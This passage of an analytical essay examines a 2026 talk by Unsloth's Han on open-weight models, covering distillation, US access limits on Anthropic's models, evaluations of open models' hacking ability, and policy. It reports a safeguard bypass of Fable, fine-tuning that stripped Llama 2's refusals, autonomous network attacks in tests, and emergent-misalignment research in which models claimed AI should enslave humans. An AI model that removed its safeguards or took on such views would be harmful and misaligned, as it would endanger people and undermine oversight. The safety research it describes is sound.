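Some of the open developers' progress comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Han described two ways of doing it. The first uses the probabilities the original model gives to each possible next word. The new model can then learn that "cat" was the most likely word and "dog" a close second, which it couldn't learn from the word "cat" alone. Closed laboratories don't provide these probabilities, so open developers use the second method. They collect a closed model's final answers to a huge variety of questions, then use GRPO to train their model to find its own reasoning to the same answers.

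"I wouldn't say this is a bad method," Han said, though he noted that some closed laboratories look down on it and object to rivals saving on training costs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Han did not mention that a developer who agrees to those terms and does it anyway is breaking a contract.

An audience member suggested that the gap could never reach zero if open developers learn from closed models, and Han partly agreed. But he thinks distillation is mainly a cheap way to enter the market. He said that stopping it would be "just a delay", and that the lag might go from four months to eight, then come back down as developers bought more data from labelling companies and invented new training methods.

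Han gave no calculation for the eight months, and it would be hard to do one without knowing what went into each model. The drought offers some support, since DeepSeek had a working method after 130 days even though open developers couldn't see o1-preview's full reasoning. But DeepSeek could still have used OpenAI's answers. If distillation is the main reason open models have kept up, eight months is probably too optimistic.

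If open models depend on closed ones, that would weaken Han's case on price much more than his case for fine-tuning. People could still repair, compress or fine-tune a model they already have, but open models would be cheaper partly because closed laboratories had paid for some of the work. If cheap copies reduced those laboratories' income enough, the laboratories would have less to spend on the next model, and eventually there would be less to copy.

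The supply of new open models would also depend on what closed laboratories choose to sell. Outsiders cannot train on the outputs of a model that never leaves the laboratory, and Epoch AI notes that laboratories already withhold some of their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Open weights would then still spread abilities that closed laboratories had released some months before, but they would be much less of an independent alternative if those laboratories stopped releasing them.

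## The 2026 dispute over open-weight risks and Han's place in it

Han gave his San Francisco talk during a dispute over who should have access to powerful AI models. The US government had just restricted the newest releases from two closed-model laboratories, and it was unclear whether open models would also be restricted.

### The June access limits

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

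The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

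Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked for the limited preview. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, whereas Anthropic had no choice.

Neither limit lasted long. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, the day after Han's talk (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

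The order is a strong example for Han's argument about control. Customers around the world lost access to Fable overnight, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". No government could have withdrawn a model that people had already downloaded. Anyone who wants governments to be able to withdraw a dangerous model will see this as the main problem with open weights.

### Han's questions

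Han found the limits understandable. He said that if he were the government, he wouldn't want critical infrastructure hacked either, and he presented a chart showing a steep rise in serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. He added that most people weren't sure whether Mythos had anything to do with the rise. The timing surprised him because he had expected controls like these at the end of the year or in 2027.

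He asked what would follow but made no proposal. He wondered whether people would need a licence to use a model, as they do to drive, whether inference providers would have to check for one, and whether there would be a "dark web" of open models that people had to torrent. He also asked what would make a model powerful enough to restrict, and whether the government would go by a benchmark or by size, such as a trillion weights.

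Minutes earlier, someone had asked Han which benchmarks people can trust, and he had answered, "None of them." If he meant that seriously, a regulator can learn very little from public leaderboards. But a government can write and run its own private tests, as the British and American institutes discussed below already do.

An audience member then asked whether the fears were just publicity from Anthropic and other big companies. Han said "yes and no". He agreed that some closed labs want to "shut down the open source ecosystem" because they think people will use open models to hack critical infrastructure, though he gave no example of a lab asking for this. He found it funny that the government was regulating those labs first.

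Han called the fear "somewhat overblown" but said the risk was "not zero percent probability". His two reasons for thinking it overblown both concern hacking. He has made no known public statement about biological weapons or losing control of AI systems.

### Can open models find the same flaws?

Han's first reason was that Mythos isn't special. He said it seemed so good at finding security flaws mainly because Anthropic had made the effort to run it on open-source code, and that open models would find flaws too if given whole codebases. He had seen this on Hacker News.

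The claim probably goes back to April, when Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Fort works at AISLE, a security company whose system uses models from various developers to find and fix flaws. All eight models detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including an open one that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time. A subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder, and only OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fully worked it out.

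However, Fort gave the models the relevant function and some context, not a whole codebase, and said the experiments didn't test whether a model could find and exploit a flaw by itself. Han's version of the claim goes well beyond what Fort tested.

Some models also raised false alarms. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. Three models reported a flaw every time, and only gpt-oss-120b never did. False alarms matter a lot when searching real software, because most code is fine. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them with serious flaws. A model that catches all five but wrongly flags one sound function in ten will also produce about 1,000 false alarms that somebody has to check.

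The security company Semgrep ran a test closer to what Han described. In its *Needles and haystacks* (2026), three closed models and two that Semgrep classed as open each got eight attempts at each flaw, working from the whole file that contained it. None gave a fully correct explanation of either flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest on the FreeBSD flaw, identifying the right function and part of the mechanism in two attempts. Qwen 3.6-plus, one of the two models classed as open, came closest on the OpenBSD flaw. It noticed the right function in every attempt but listed it first only once.

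Semgrep's results support Han on one point, since the open models did about as badly as the closed models then on general sale. They count against the idea that Mythos's only advantage was that someone had pointed it at the code. But eight attempts is a small sample. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries would fail all eight about 92% of the time, so a patient user might get further than Semgrep did.

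Open models do win on some narrower tasks. For *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Semgrep tested models on finding places where a program lets one user reach another's data. Mythos came 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws it found, and an open-weight model beat it on that measure and on accuracy for $4.29 a run. The ranking is shaky because Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method from the others, and Mythos was also looking for many other kinds of flaw.

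### From finding flaws to using them

An attacker who finds a flaw must still exploit it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, AISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. CAISI (2026) reported results for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable closed models used an average of 20 of the flaws to gain full control of the program, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

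Kimi K3 did better in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open model when Han spoke, and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. So less than a month after Han called the fear somewhat overblown, a model whose developer was about to publish the weights could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone had given it initial access.

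Attackers can try again, so a one-in-ten success rate gives them a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Han had made the same point earlier in the talk, when he told programmers that a model that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in five independent tries about 97% of the time. The simulation had no active defenders or alarms, but at a real company, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

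Giving his second reason, Han conceded that someone could, in theory, run an open model on every public code repository and exploit what it found, but asked, "who has the infrastructure to do this?" He also suggested that GitHub might detect and ban anyone who tried, and said there were many other layers of security.

Infrastructure is the weakest part of this argument. AISI estimated that a full-length run of the network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, so even ten tries with GLM-5.2 would cost $460. Searching every public repository would cost far more, but an attacker targeting one company doesn't need to. GitHub can block someone who downloads suspicious amounts of code, but it can't see what they do with the code afterwards.

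An attacker who rents a model uses a provider that may be watching. Running the model privately avoids this, and Unsloth works to reduce the cost of the hardware needed to do so. Han can't easily argue both that anyone should be able to run a strong model at home and that attackers will lack the machines. His better defence is to point to the other layers of security, because the tests so far have mostly left them out. Heavy compression may also spoil a model for long attacks before it makes the model cheap enough for attackers to run privately, but Unsloth's own results suggest that this protection is weaker for larger models.

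### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

By late July, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Axios reported that both laboratories were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open weights. Despite the headline, Axios did not report that either had called for a ban. An OpenAI spokesperson said that progress in Chinese models was "not an argument against openness". One critic Axios cited, Trump administration adviser David Sacks, said such scrutiny could produce safety rules that entrench the largest companies.

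On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). An August copy lists more than 200 organisations, including Unsloth, NVIDIA, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

Much of the letter matches what Han had been saying since 2024. The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without paying top prices, keep control of their own data, and avoid dependence on one supplier. They ask politicians not to impose "premature restrictions". They are more direct about risk than Han was. They accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure that others could breach or misuse.

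Anthropic replied within days, in a first-person statement evidently by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic says it has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei thinks banning American businesses from using open-weight models would be pointless, because the people likely to misuse them aren't legitimate American businesses. He instead asks for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from testing.

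This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic wants to shut open source down, at least as a description of its public position. Amodei agrees with the letter about access, competition and customer control. His main disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defenders would need years to develop and distribute protection. With software, a defender can at least use the same model to find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, although many organisations are slow to install fixes.

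Mandatory testing could still work like a ban on the strongest open models. A closed model with dangerous skills might pass if its developer filters requests and watches for misuse, since users can't remove those protections. A realistic test of an open model has to assume that someone will try to remove its protections. If the model is good enough at hacking without them, it fails, however carefully its developer trained it. Anthropic's position implies that a truly dangerous model should fail. Where the threshold is set therefore matters more than whether anyone calls the policy a "ban", and Han had asked about the threshold in June. Regulators would also have to decide whether the modified copies that people make with tools like Unsloth need separate tests.

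Both sides have a financial stake, since closed laboratories would gain from tighter rules on open competitors and Unsloth depends on a steady supply of open models.

### Policy from August to December

On 4 August, the White House showed AI companies the framework President Trump had ordered in June for voluntary government review of new models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that open models would be exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the exemption covers open models made by American companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

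Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media, gives the most detail on Han's question. Developers would submit a closed American model for review if benchmarks showed "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities, a phrase that companies and officials may interpret differently. Open models could face review later if their capabilities improved sharply.

The exemption makes some sense if open models can do only what reviewers have already seen closed ones do. But it means the government can scrutinize a closed model for up to 30 days, though the company could withdraw it later, while an open model can be released without any scrutiny and can't be withdrawn.

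In early September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A week later, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a draft that would combine this blocking power with a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. The power to block a model is useful for open weights only before release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

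By mid-October, Washington had not banned Chinese open models. It also had not added their developers to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, over allegations of large-scale distillation. It had already listed Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, in January 2025. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation, and support for American competitors. The argument continued in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The August framework deals with developers and does not include the user licences Han had wondered about.

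### Safeguards that anyone can retrain

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests much as Unsloth's users teach it a new skill, by training it on examples, and further training can undo those refusals. In October 2023, two months before Unsloth's launch, Simon Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to reduce the refusal rate of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1%, with one GPU and less than $200. Han's software therefore didn't create the problem, although any tool that makes fine-tuning cheaper also makes it cheaper to remove refusals.

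Closed developers have other protections, such as filters, monitoring and the power to ban users. AISI points out that a developer who releases weights gives these up permanently. The developer of a closed model can fix a safeguard that fails, but can't change copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Open models' safeguards were also often weak before anyone removed them. They barely interfered with AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Kimi K3's didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

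One way to deal with this is to test the worst case before release. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers reported the results of training the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models.

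That is a sensible test, and decent evidence that releasing gpt-oss didn't add much danger at the time. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and someone may later find a better way to train the same weights. The result also depended on the closed model being fairly safe. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Showing that an open model was no more capable than those would be much less reassuring.

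Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about risky biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities, and fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the relevant text largely failed to restore the knowledge. Earlier safeguards had broken down after far less fine-tuning. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might be able to look up what it was never taught.

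Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out specialised papers on viruses and still have a useful general model, but it is hard to remove the skill of finding security flaws without also losing the skill of fixing them, which programmers want. Filtering also has to happen before the original training, so no one, including Unsloth, can add it to a model that is already public. Amodei mentions newer work by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules as another promising method. For now, AISI thinks that no approach guarantees safety, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

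Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so American rules on release don't apply to their developers. A safer American model would reduce the risk only if people chose it over the alternatives, and someone planning an attack has no reason to choose it.

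### Safety research with open weights

Open weights also help AI safety research. AISI uses them to study model transparency, and some of that work is impossible without access to the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

Cheap fine-tuning is also part of the dispute. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. Some of the models then behaved badly on unrelated topics, for example by generating claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The finding gave safety researchers a new reason to worry about narrow training, including the ordinary fine-tuning that Unsloth's users do.

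The strongest effect was in GPT-4o, a closed model that the team trained through OpenAI's paid service, so the discovery didn't require open weights. But the team also found a weaker effect in open models, and its published code for training them uses Unsloth. Other researchers could then repeat the experiment without OpenAI's permission. They could also examine what had changed inside the models, which OpenAI's service didn't allow.
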